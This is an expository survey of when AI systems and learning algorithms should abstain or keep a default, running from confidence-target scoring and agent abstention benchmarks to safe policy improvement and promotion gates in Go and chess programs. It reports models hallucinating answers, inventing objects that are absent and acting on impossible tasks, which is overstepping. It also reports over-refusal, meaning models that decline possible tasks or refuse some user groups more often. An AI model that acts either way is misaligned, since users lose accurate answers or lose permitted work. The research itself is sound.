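Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. An answer held at 80 percent confidence earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it. One held at 60 percent earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its own formula gives 3.)

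Some examinations for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalised wrong answers. Stating the confidence target matters because a model should be more cautious when the penalty is higher, so no single level of caution is best for every penalty. A well-calibrated model that is told the target can adjust to it, and testers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at several targets. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since a separate test for hallucination would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded guessing.

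Penalties can change a ranking considerably. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) rescored published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows three of the models, with results as percentages of questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 | −53.5 |
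| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| A program that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first among the eight models and o1-preview falls to fifth. These are older models, and they might have declined more often if their prompts had mentioned the penalty.

The program that always declines outscores every model in the table. Ravikumar defends the scoring on the grounds that a model outscores this program whenever its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than the target. The best model here, o1-preview, was right on 47 percent of its attempts, so it would outscore the program at any target below that. He therefore recommends publishing scores at a range of targets, so that users can look up the one that matches how harmful errors are for them.

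The scoring also needs correct answer keys. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. A model that declines a faulty question gets less credit than one that gives the key's wrong answer.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Many recent models write many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, commonly in mathematics. This training makes them better at solving problems but may also make them worse at recognising problems that have no solution.

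AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, tests this with 20 datasets. They include questions that nobody can answer, questions that leave out necessary details and questions that rest on a false premise. Its main finding on reasoning, according to Ravikumar, is that abstention was 24 percent worse on average after reasoning training, even in subjects the training had covered. The models used their extra steps to make up the missing information. The average comes from only two pairs of models, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

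Ravikumar also describes a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. After training on school mathematics problems that involved no tools, models were more likely to call tools that did not exist or did not fit the task. He argues that the training rewarded a numerical answer and never rewarded declining, and that the habit of answering carried over to other tasks.

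Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested abstention in robotics by giving models photographs of real scenes and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. An instruction might ask for a rubber duck that isn't there, or ask the robot to hand over a block without touching it. The best of the six models they compared, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39 percent of the instructions. Within the GPT-5.4 family, allowing more reasoning lowered the abstention rate.

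The models abstained on 41 percent of requests for missing objects but on fewer than 3 percent of requests that could refer to several objects, such as "move the wooden block" when the table holds more than one. Given an ambiguous request, they usually picked an object. Yeke and colleagues count this as a failure, but Chow's rule suggests that whether it is one depends on the stakes. If moving the wrong block takes a moment to undo, a guess may be less trouble for the user than a question. It is harder to defend inventing an object that isn't in the scene, which GPT-5.4 did in 430 cases.

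### Current agents

Newer models do better, though the best still miss many cases. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but a change to the data, tools or rules makes one of them impossible. With a simple set-up, GPT-6 Astra correctly declined 81.7 percent of the impossible tasks and got both tasks right in 70 percent of pairs. Claude Opus 5 declined 60 percent and got both right in 38.3 percent. Mistral Large 3 declined only 6.7 percent. With 60 pairs, the top scores have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

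A stronger model is not always better at declining. In the same test, the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite declined 71.7 percent of the impossible tasks, more than Opus 5. Liu and colleagues, whose paired test includes the travel agent program that cancelled a flight too early, found that abstention was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks. Thirteen of their 17 models got both versions right, acting in one and abstaining in the other, in fewer than half the pairs. A program that ignores the task and acts with probability a would get both right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25 percent.

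In 37 percent of Liu and colleagues' pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent starts using its tools. For example, a file may give one date and the official register another. An agent that decides only at the start whether to proceed will miss these cases, so agents have to keep reconsidering as they work.

### Stopping partway through a chain of reasoning

The same is true when a model reasons about a single question, because an attempt may look promising at first and fail later. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model abandon its attempt at any point. A correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and stopping is worth a fixed amount r between 0 and 1, which represents the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model. After each token (a word or part of a word), a small added network estimates V, the probability that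 the final answer will be correct given everything written so far. The model stops if

V < r.

This is Chow's rule applied at every step, with r in place of 1 − d. To train the added network, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish many attempts, marked each as right or wrong, and gave that mark to every point in the attempt. The network learned to predict the final result. Judging each intermediate answer would be less useful, because the model may later correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

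The method was tested on two small models, with about 4 and 7 billion parameters. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the smaller model, Phi-3, solved 16 percent when it answered everything. When it could drop 90 percent of the problems, 64 percent of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 34 percent for the best alternative method. For the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose from 43 to 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative. The alternatives decided whether to drop a problem either before the model began or at one fixed point in its reasoning.

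These figures apply when the model answers only one problem in ten. On an easier set of school problems, declining to answer 10 percent of them raised accuracy from about 88 to 92 percent. The method also saved computation because the model stopped, on average, in the first half of its reasoning. Deciding before it started reasoning saved somewhat more.

Calibration matters here as it did for the sorting machine. If operators base r on the real value of the fallback, the estimates of V must be accurate. Operators who only want to decline a certain share of questions can set the cutoff on a sample, and Davidov and colleagues show that accuracy then depends only on the order of the estimates.

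Even with perfect estimates, the rule can stop too early. Suppose success is worth 1, stopping is worth 0.3, and the current attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, so the rule stops. If a few more lines would show whether the chance is really 5 or 45 percent, with both equally likely, then waiting to decide is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.375. That is better than stopping now unless producing those lines reduces the value by more than 0.075. Good's theorem applies here too, with the extra reasoning as the observation. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never does worse than answering everything or deciding from the question alone. To prove the same against a single later check, they need a further condition, such as that attempts which look weak do not recover before that check.

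### Declining too often

A model that learns to decline may also refuse questions it could have answered. Luo and colleagues measured this by telling GPT-5.6 Luna in its prompt when to abstain. With this instruction, the model declined 68.3 percent of impossible tasks, up from 61.7 percent, but completed 63.3 percent of possible ones, down from 68.3 percent. The tasks came in pairs, and the model got both right in slightly fewer pairs than before.

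These are changes of only three or four tasks out of 60, but they show why the mix of tasks matters. Half the test tasks were impossible, while most requests in ordinary use are probably possible. If 100 requests in 1,000 were impossible, the same changes would produce about 7 more correct refusals and 45 fewer completed tasks. The instruction would then be worth adding only if wrongly acting on an impossible request did about seven times as much harm as failing to complete a possible one.

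A test that contains only impossible tasks cannot show whether a model also declines tasks it should carry out. Yeke and colleagues raised abstention from 18 to 91 percent in a robot-planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, by telling it when to abstain. The improvement suggests that the model could already recognise many unsuitable instructions but had not treated declining as an option. However, they did not test it on instructions it should have followed, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

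Retraining can have the same side effect. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, as Ravikumar describes it, training stopped the models from misusing tools only by making them less useful. He also warns that models may refuse some groups of users more often than others. A model that knows little about medicine in Swahili is right to decline many medical questions in that language, but an average over all languages would hide how often Swahili speakers get no answer. He recommends reporting refusals and accuracy separately for each group, using questions of similar difficulty, to show whether the model declines because it lacks knowledge or because it is more cautious with some people.

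The best reply to the objection is that a system can improve at both tasks if it gets better at telling them apart. Luo and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Luna unchanged and revised its harness, the surrounding program that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. They repeatedly used the system's failures to create harder pairs of tasks, then changed the harness to handle them. A revised version could replace the current one only if, on separate tasks, neither the abstention rate nor the share of pairs solved fell, and at least one rose. Including the pairs in this acceptance gate guards against versions that simply refuse more often.

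The final harness added checks on whether missing information could still be found and whether different sources agreed. On the 60 test pairs, Luna declined 83.3 percent of the impossible tasks and completed 76.7 percent of the possible ones, both higher than at the start. The same harness raised the share of pairs solved by an average of 12.5 percentage points across 19 other models, a gain that simply refusing more often could not have produced.

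The gain varied by model. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of declining impossible tasks rose by 13 percentage points, but its share of solved pairs rose by less than 2, so most of its extra refusals did not produce a solved pair. The harness also roughly doubled the typical cost of running a model. Even so, Luna with the new harness solved as many pairs as GPT-6 Astra with the simple one, at about 85 percent lower cost.

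## Acting or keeping the default: treatment policies and irreversible mistakes

When a language model declines a question, the user can ask someone else, but a clinic that is unsure which drug suits a patient still has to do something. It usually follows its current practice, which is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The clinic would like to know how a new policy would perform before trying it on patients.

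### Proof of improvement from old records

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, evaluate a new policy using records of an old one. Suppose a clinic gave each of 400 patients one of two drugs at random, and 62 percent recovered. A doctor now proposes choosing the drug by the patient's age. In the records, 200 patients received the drug that the new rule would have picked, and 136 of them recovered, so the rule's estimated recovery rate is 68 percent.

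In general, the method weights each record by how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded actions. If the old policy took an action half the time and the new one would take it 80 percent of the time, the weight is 1.6. These ratios multiply over a series of decisions, so a record of ten such actions has a weight of about 110, and a few lucky records can dominate the estimate.

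To guard against luck, the method calculates a lower confidence bound, a figure that exceeds the policy's true value at most, say, 5 percent of the time. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), a companion paper by the same three researchers, presents one such bound. The clinic adopts the new policy only if the bound is at least the baseline of 62 percent. With 400 records the bound is about 60 percent, so the clinic keeps its current practice. With 1,600 records and the same recovery rates, the bound rises to 64 percent and the clinic switches.

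The method uses a fifth of the records to search for a promising policy, then tests that policy once on the rest. This avoids the added risk of testing several policies on the same records.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The most cautious makes no assumption about the shape of the data, and it made no errors in 100,000 simulated trials, although an error rate of 5 percent was allowed. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which repeatedly resamples the records), rely on approximations and need less data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, the most cautious bound never changed the policy when it had data from only 50 runs, but it could find an improvement with 900. The bootstrap could find one with as few as 50. All three wrongly accepted a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases on this task, so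 even the least cautious was stricter than necessary.

The method can also run repeatedly, using the best policy accepted so far to collect new records. With the two less cautious bounds, this version scored between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 runs on Mountain Car, compared with about 0.6 for a single search and test on 200 runs. But the risk of a false pass grows with each round. The original paper put the total risk at no more than 2δ, where δ is the risk in one round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k rounds. If δ is 5 percent, the total risk over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50 percent, rather than the 10 percent given by the original formula.

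In these experiments the baseline also stayed fixed at the first policy's performance, so the guarantee protected against falling below the starting point but not against replacing a good later policy with a slightly worse one. Users can raise the baseline after each improvement, but the next candidate then needs stronger evidence to pass.

### "No Solution Found"

If the candidate fails its test, the algorithm returns the message "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extended the approach to a wider family called Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a harm and the highest acceptable probability of causing it, δ. The designer then has to build an algorithm that satisfies

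Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g measures the harm, where values above zero are unacceptable. An ordinary algorithm might subtract a penalty for harm from its score, but a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. A Seldonian algorithm instead treats the limit on harm as a separate condition.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. A standard learning algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its scoring penalised low blood sugar. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy, and it could improve on the initial treatment with three to six months of data.

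They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 students from entrance examinations. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other with about 95 percent probability.

"No Solution Found" has different consequences in these two cases. The diabetic patient continues with the current doses, while a university with no existing prediction method still has none. The safety of the answer therefore depends on the default. If a patient's current dose is already causing harm, keeping it continues that harm, however cautious the test.

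As with any gate, users also need to know how often the algorithm finds a solution and how much that solution improves the outcome. The guarantee covers only harms that the user has defined, so an insulin policy that made low blood sugar rarer could still cause another problem that nobody had thought to measure.

### Abstaining for some patients

High-confidence policy improvement accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, but the evidence for a new treatment may be strong for older patients and weak for younger ones. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, let a policy choose one of two treatments for some patients and abstain for others. The method has four steps:

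1. Split the records in half. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value, within a limited class such as small decision trees.
2. Collect every policy in the class that did almost as well. The permitted gap shrinks as the number of records grows, and is wider for policies that disagree with the leader about more patients.
3. Turn each of these policies into an abstaining one. Where it agrees with the leader, it keeps its choice, and where it disagrees, it abstains.
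4. On the second half of the records, choose the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, counting a small bonus for each abstention.

For example, suppose the best rule is to give a new drug to everyone over 60, and another rule that does almost as well is to give it to everyone over 50. The combined policy assigns the new drug to patients over 60 and the old drug to those under 50. It abstains for patients in between, because the two rules differ there and the records aren't enough to tell which is right.

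An abstention is scored as the average outcome of the two treatments, as if a coin flip had decided, plus the bonus p. Suppose a doctor knows that one drug has a recovery rate 20 points higher than the other, but is only 70 percent sure which one it is. Choosing the likelier drug gains 10 points over a coin flip if the doctor is right and loses 10 if not, for an average gain of 4 points. If the bonus is 5 points, it exceeds that gain, so the doctor should abstain, following Chow's rule with treatments in place of answers.

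Abstaining does not itself improve a patient's outcome, so the bonus for it needs a justification. The bonus could represent the advantage of a specialist who does better than a coip flip on the cases referred to them. Sawarni and colleagues show that it can also represent doubt about whether old data still apply. For instance, a treatment's effects may have changed since the records were made because a vaccine has been updated. If the change could lower outcomes by up to α, committing to one treatment risks losing α, while choosing at random risks only α/2. Maximising the worst-case result is then equivalent to using a bonus of α/2.

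The main theorem concerns regret, the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best policy in the class. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

[d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p n κ²).

Here n is the number of records, d measures how complex the class of policies is, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and κ is the lowest probability with which the old policy gave any patient either treatment. Ignoring the logarithm, 100 times as many records reduce this limit to a hundredth of its value. Without abstention, the usual limit falls only to a tenth, because it is proportional to 1/√n.

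Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because the learned policy receives a bonus for abstaining, while the best policy it is compared with never abstains. If abstaining has no real benefit and the patients the policy abstains on get a random treatment, the guarantee returns to the slower rate. The guarantee is also weaker when the data come from a policy that rarely gave some patients one of the treatments. If some patients had only a 5 percent chance of one treatment, κ² is a hundredth of its value in an even trial, and the limit is 100 times higher. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which is plausible in a randomised trial but often doubtful in ordinary hospital data.

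### Overriding a baseline

To improve safely on a baseline policy, Sawarni and colleagues replace each abstention with the baseline's choice. They repeat the learning with several abstention bonuses, from small to large, and the candidates learned with larger bonuses tend to override the baseline for fewer patients. They then test each candidate on a separate sample and adopt the first whose lower confidence bound shows a gain over the baseline. If none passes, they keep the baseline. With five bonuses, a total error budget of 5 percent allows each test 1 percent.

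Changing fewer decisions can make a real gain easier to prove. Suppose a new treatment raises the outcome by 15 points for 200 of 1,000 test patients and has no average effect on the other 800. Giving it to all 1,000 or only to those 200 improves the average by the same 3 points, but every changed decision adds noise to the comparison. If the estimated effect for a single patient typically varies by 80 points, the selective policy passes the 1 percent test because it needs a gain of only about 2.7 points, while the policy that treats everyone fails because it needs about 5.9.

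In simulations, Sawarni and colleagues compared this procedure with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method that finds the policy with the highest estimated value and tests it once. They used between 200 and 5,000 records and varied the noise and the room for improvement over the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions, the procedure made the outcome worse at most 5 percent of the time. With 1,000 or more records, it found improvements more often than the other methods, and the policies it accepted had the largest average gain.

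The simpler method did better with 500 records or fewer, probably because the abstaining method splits its data more times and applies a stricter test to each candidate, both of which hurt its performance when data are scarce. The data were artificial, with a known and fairly simple treatment effect, so the sample size at which the abstaining method overtakes the simpler one could be quite different in a hospital.

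### "I don't know" and asking for help

The idea of abstaining where plausible rules disagree is older. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learners that may say "I don't know" a limited number of times but must be accurate whenever they answer, apart from a small allowed probability of failure. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the correct answer, possibly with noise.

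One example is a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. The owner wants to predict fights but doesn't know who either person is. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs. If all the remaining pairs give the same prediction for tonight's crowd, the owner makes that prediction. Otherwise the owner says "I don't know" and watches what happens, which rules out at least one pair. The owner therefore says "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorising the result for every possible crowd could take 1,024 evenings.

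However, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose it has to discover which of 40 yes-or-no conditions must all hold for something to happen. If it can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, it makes at most 41 mistakes. If it isn't allowed to make mistakes, it may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. A learner should therefore accept mistakes that do little harm if it learns as much from them as it would from abstaining.

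Saying "I don't know" can also lead an agent to explore more. Li and colleagues describe an agent that travels repeatedly between two points by one of three routes. If it guesses the costs of roads it hasn't tried, it may settle on a route that costs 13 and never discover one that costs 12. An agent that recognises which costs it doesn't know can provisionally treat them as zero, which encourages it to try the untested road. This works well if the worst result is a slow journey, but an agent that treats unknown dangers as harmless could try something fatal.

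A learner can avoid the risk of an irreversible wrong guess by asking someone who already knows the answer. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, combined a teacher's demonstrations with the learner's own exploration. Later, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, noted that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. They argue that AI systems in high-stakes uses should have a designated supervisor to consult. But supervisors cost money, and one may not be available when a decision is urgent.

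### When one mistake can cost any amount

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask what a system can do without a supervisor. In each round, the system sees an input and either abstains or follows a policy it already has. Abstaining gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The system observes the reward for acting only when it acts, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

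Bandit algorithms, the standard algorithms for this kind of problem, begin by trying every action at least once. If no action can lose more than 1, trying ten actions once each loses at most 10, and a long run of good choices will make up for that. This argument fails when losses have no limit. Suppose an input's distance from familiar conditions is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and that acting loses an amount equal to the distance. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, and there are infinitely many, so the expected loss from a single careless try is infinite.

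Even a cautious system can do badly when inputs are very unfamiliar. Suppose the system will run for T rounds and every input is at distance T from familiar conditions. Acting might earn 1 every round, or it might lose roughly T every round. A system that never acts misses out on a total of T in the first case, and one that acts even once loses about T in the second. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee good results in both cases.

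They therefore assume that the existing policy is beneficial at a reference point representing familiar conditions, and that the value of acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance from that point. At distance r, acting can then lose at most L × r. The algorithm draws a trusted region around the reference point with a radius of ln T, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. For a million rounds, the radius is about 14. If L is 1, no action inside the region loses more than about 14 on average, which is small compared with the million that the system could earn.

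Outside the region, the system always abstains. It divides the inside into small cells and keeps an average of the results in each. It stops acting in a cell for good once

average result + margin for chance + margin for differences within the cell < 0.

At that point, even the most favourable reading of the evidence is that acting does harm on average. Until then, the system acts on every input in the cell, including the first, when it has no results.

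For inputs described by n numbers, the expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of inputs outside the region),

where σ² measures the noise in the results. Regret here is what the system loses compared with always making the better choice. The proof also requires that inputs arrive independently from one unchanging source, and that the designer knows L, σ² and T in advance, though a standard technique can remove the need to know T.

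Under these conditions, the average regret per round approaches zero, but possibly very slowly. Even with one number per input and a constant factor of 1, the first term exceeds T until about 25 million rounds. A system that always abstains never has a regret above T, so the formula gives no useful guarantee before then. With ten numbers per input, the first term grows almost in proportion to T.

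The algorithm did better in simulations than this suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran it for up to 500,000 rounds with one number per input and compared it with a standard bandit algorithm. When acting was harmful far from the reference point and distant inputs were fairly common, the standard algorithm had enormous losses, while theirs learned where to act. When distant inputs were rare, the standard algorithm also did well. In the setting where distant inputs were common, about 5 percent of inputs fell outside the trusted region. If acting had been safe everywhere, the cautious algorithm would have given up about 24,000 of a possible 500,000 in reward.

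### Two burdens of proof

When the evidence is weak, high-confidence policy improvement keeps the default, because it requires proof of a benefit before changing it. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm still acts in that case if it is inside its trusted region, where it stops only when the evidence proves harm.

| Plausible range for the average value of acting | Proof of benefit required | Proof of harm required |
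|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Act | Act |
| Includes zero | Keep the default | Act |
| No data yet | Keep the default | Act |
| Entirely below zero | Keep the default | Keep the default |

Acting on weak evidence can be sensible if the results will guide many later decisions. Suppose a new kind of case appears, and acting on it is equally likely to be worth +0.5 every time or −2 every time. For a single decision, the break-even rule requires an 80 percent chance of benefit, so the system should abstain. But suppose 20 tries are enough to find out which value is right, and such cases will come up 1,000 times. Trying gains 500 if the value is +0.5 and loses 40 if it is −2, for an average gain of 230. With only 50 such cases, trying would lose 7.5 on average, so the system should abstain.

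The size of the worst loss matters just as much. If each bad try lost 200 instead of 2, finding out would mean losing 4,000, and the benefit over even 1,000 future cases would not justify that. The algorithm can act without proof because the trusted region keeps it away from losses of that size. It reverses the burden of proof only where the designer has already assumed that mistakes are tolerable.

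The assumption that rewards change smoothly may be wrong, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge. Two patients may look almost identical in every recorded respect, yet a drug that helps one could kill the other because of something else that patient is taking. The trusted region may then contain fatal cases. Liaw and Plaut also point out that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any loss. The trusted region grows with the number of rounds for the same reason, so a system expected to run longer will accept larger single losses. This is reasonable for money, but later successes do not make up for a patient's death. Liaw and Plaut suggest modelling such harms as traps that the system can never leave.

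Requiring proof of benefit is most justified when a system can gather evidence without acting. A company can run a candidate model on test tasks while the current model continues to serve customers, so it has little reason to release the candidate just to learn about it. Wu and colleagues' statistical gate works this way. If only real use can reveal a candidate's effects, the same rule may block a good candidate indefinitely, and a small trial with limited possible harm would be more useful.

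### Learning while holding back

One objection to all these methods is that a system that never acts never learns. The objection is stronger against some methods than others, because keeping the default does not always mean doing nothing. A clinic that rejects a new policy still treats patients, and their records can support a stronger test later. The clinic in the opening example went from rejecting the policy to accepting it just by collecting 1,200 more records.

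Those records are useful only if the old policy sometimes does what the new one would do. If the clinic stopped choosing drugs at random and gave everyone the first drug, it could not learn how well the second one works from those records, however many it collected. High-confidence policy improvement underestimates a policy here, so it errs towards keeping the default, possibly forever. A clinic can prevent this by continuing to vary the treatment where doctors have no good reason to prefer either drug. Sawarni and colleagues' method identifies patients for whom this might be appropriate, since it abstains where good policies disagree. They also describe a version that uses a third set of records to choose treatments for patients on whom the first version abstained.

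Learners that say "I don't know" avoid the problem because they receive an answer each time they abstain, and a supervisor can also supply answers. Liaw and Plaut's system receives no such answers, so it has to learn by acting inside the trusted region. It learns nothing about inputs outside that region, and the region does not expand during a run, even if acting turns out to be beneficial in every cell near its edge. Liaw and Plaut suggest letting good results in one cell justify trying its neighbours, so the system could explore gradually from what it already knows.

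## The promotion test in AlphaGo Zero and its removal in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, had a strict test for accepting new versions, even though it could explore freely because a lost game harms nobody. Later in 2017, DeepMind dropped the test from the program's successor, AlphaZero, which still learned to play better than any human.

### AlphaGo Zero's gate

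Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a training process with three parts that run at the same time:

1. The best network so far plays against itself, in batches of 25,000 games. Before each move, a search guided by the network simulates 1,600 possible continuations.
2. A learner trains a network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
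3. After every 1,000 training steps, the newly trained network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over as the best network and generates the games from then on.

Silver and colleagues chose the 55 percent margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone". To pass, a new network must win at least 221 of the 400 evaluation games. If the games are independent, the binomial distribution gives the network's chance of doing so.

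| True win rate of the new network | Chance of passing | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% (slightly worse) | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 50% (equal) | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 52.5% (slightly better) | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| 55% (better) | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| 60% (much better) | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The gate would falsely promote about two of every 100 networks exactly as good as the incumbent. It would fail to promote about 85 of every 100 that truly win 52.5 percent of games, and about 52 of every 100 that truly win 55 percent. The test has a significance level of about 2 percent and low power against small gains.

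The main three-day run had 700,000 training steps, so there were about 700 tests. If no new network had been better than the incumbent, about 14 would still have passed by chance. The tests would have taken about 280,000 games, equal to 6 percent of the 4.9 million self-play games.

The gate delayed small improvements but did not discard them, so a missed improvement hurt AlphaGo Zero less than these figures suggest. When a network failed, training continued from the newer weights rather than the incumbent's, and the gate determined only which network generated the games. Suppose each new network wins 52.5 percent of its games against the one before. The first has a 15 percent chance of replacing the incumbent, but because the gains add up, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of the first three will pass.

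### What AlphaZero changed

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi with a separate network for each. For each game, AlphaZero continually updates one network and uses the latest version to generate self-play games, whether or not it is stronger than the version before. It has no test matches and does not keep a separate best network.

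AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. If the two programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would do at least that well only about 3 percent of the time, so it was probably the stronger player. But the promotion test was only one of several differences between them, so the match doesn't show whether removing it helped.

| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero, Go |
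|---|---|---|
| Network that generates games | Best so far, after a test | Latest, without a test |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Uses the board's symmetry | Yes | No |

AlphaZero had more than four times as many games to learn from. It used half as many simulations per move, so it did about twice as much search in total if the games were of similar length. The extra data could explain the whole win, so removing the promotion test might have helped, made no difference or done some harm. Silver and colleagues also did not try to match the much longer training of the strongest AlphaGo Zero.

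The result shows that a program of this kind can reach superhuman strength without a gate. AlphaZero also lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and only eight of 100 against Elmo, a champion shogi program. To measure what the gate contributes, researchers would have to train several copies of one program with it and several without, keeping everything else the same.

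### What later projects did

Independent programmers built their own versions. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a reimplementation of AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength after nine days on 2,000 graphics processors. *MiniZero* (2023), a framework for training programs on several games, also uses the latest network to generate games. Leela Zero, a volunteer project to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, kept the 55 percent promotion test, as did a later Go project described in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022). *RL-Scope* (2021) describes a lighter test in another Go program, Minigo, in which the current and new networks play a 100-game match and the winner generates the next games.

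KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, kept the promotion test but loosened it. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, required a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games. This test passes 78 percent of networks with a true win rate of 52.5 percent, compared with 15 percent under AlphaGo Zero's test. It also passes 53 percent of networks equal in strength to the current one and 26 percent of those with a true win rate of 47.5 percent. The main run used at most 28 graphics processors at a time, two of them for the promotion test.

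A simple calculation shows why a loose gate can make sense. Suppose 60 of 100 new networks would win 52.5 percent of games against the incumbent and 40 would win 47.5 percent, and that promoting a worse network does as much harm as promoting a better one does good. AlphaGo Zero's gate would promote about 9 of the better networks and almost none of the worse ones, for a net gain of 9. KataGo's would promote 47 better and 10 or 11 worse, for a net gain of about 36. Promoting all 100 would give a net gain of 20. The calculation leaves out the computation needed for the test games, and it treats each decision as final, although a network in training can still improve after a bad promotion or a refusal.

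KataGo's developers later made the gate optional. Their guide, *Selfplay Training*, says training works perfectly well without a gate and uses less computing power. They still recommend one at the start of a project, when it can help find bugs.

### The dispute over Leela Chess Zero

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a chess program based on AlphaZero, argued publicly about the same choice. In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, Linscott (2018) announced that the project would replace its 55 percent gate with a much weaker rule, which let a new network generate games unless it scored more than 50 points below the incumbent on the Elo rating scale. A 50-point deficit means an expected score of about 43 percent. Linscott admitted that the rule was not statistically sound.

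A user soon asked why a network that had scored 18 points lower had passed. A supporter of the change replied that the difference was within statistical noise. This was reasonable, because chance alone can easily shift the result of a 600-game match with few draws by nearly 30 points either way. He also argued that a program escapes bad habits faster when it plays using what it has just learned, and that a network with a serious bug would still fail the test.

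Other users worried that small losses would add up. Three networks in a row had passed with scores of −46, −28 and −18, a total of −92, although a single network scoring −56 would have been rejected. One user proposed accepting only networks with a positive score. Michel Van den Bergh pointed out that if all the networks were equally strong, half would still score above zero, so accepting only those would produce a rising graph even if the program had not improved. He added that a weaker network might become an improvement after more training, so accepting it might do little harm.

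Critics of the weaker safeguard pointed to the project's progress graph, where network 92 was 130 points below network 83. But in a direct match, network 92 came out 20 points ahead. Van den Bergh explained that the graph added up results from matches that each covered only a few openings, which changed over time. The graph also relied on the same matches used to select networks. Another user then ran a 64-game match in which network 94 finished about 40 points behind network 83. A match that short has a margin of error of about 85 points, so this result was also inconclusive.

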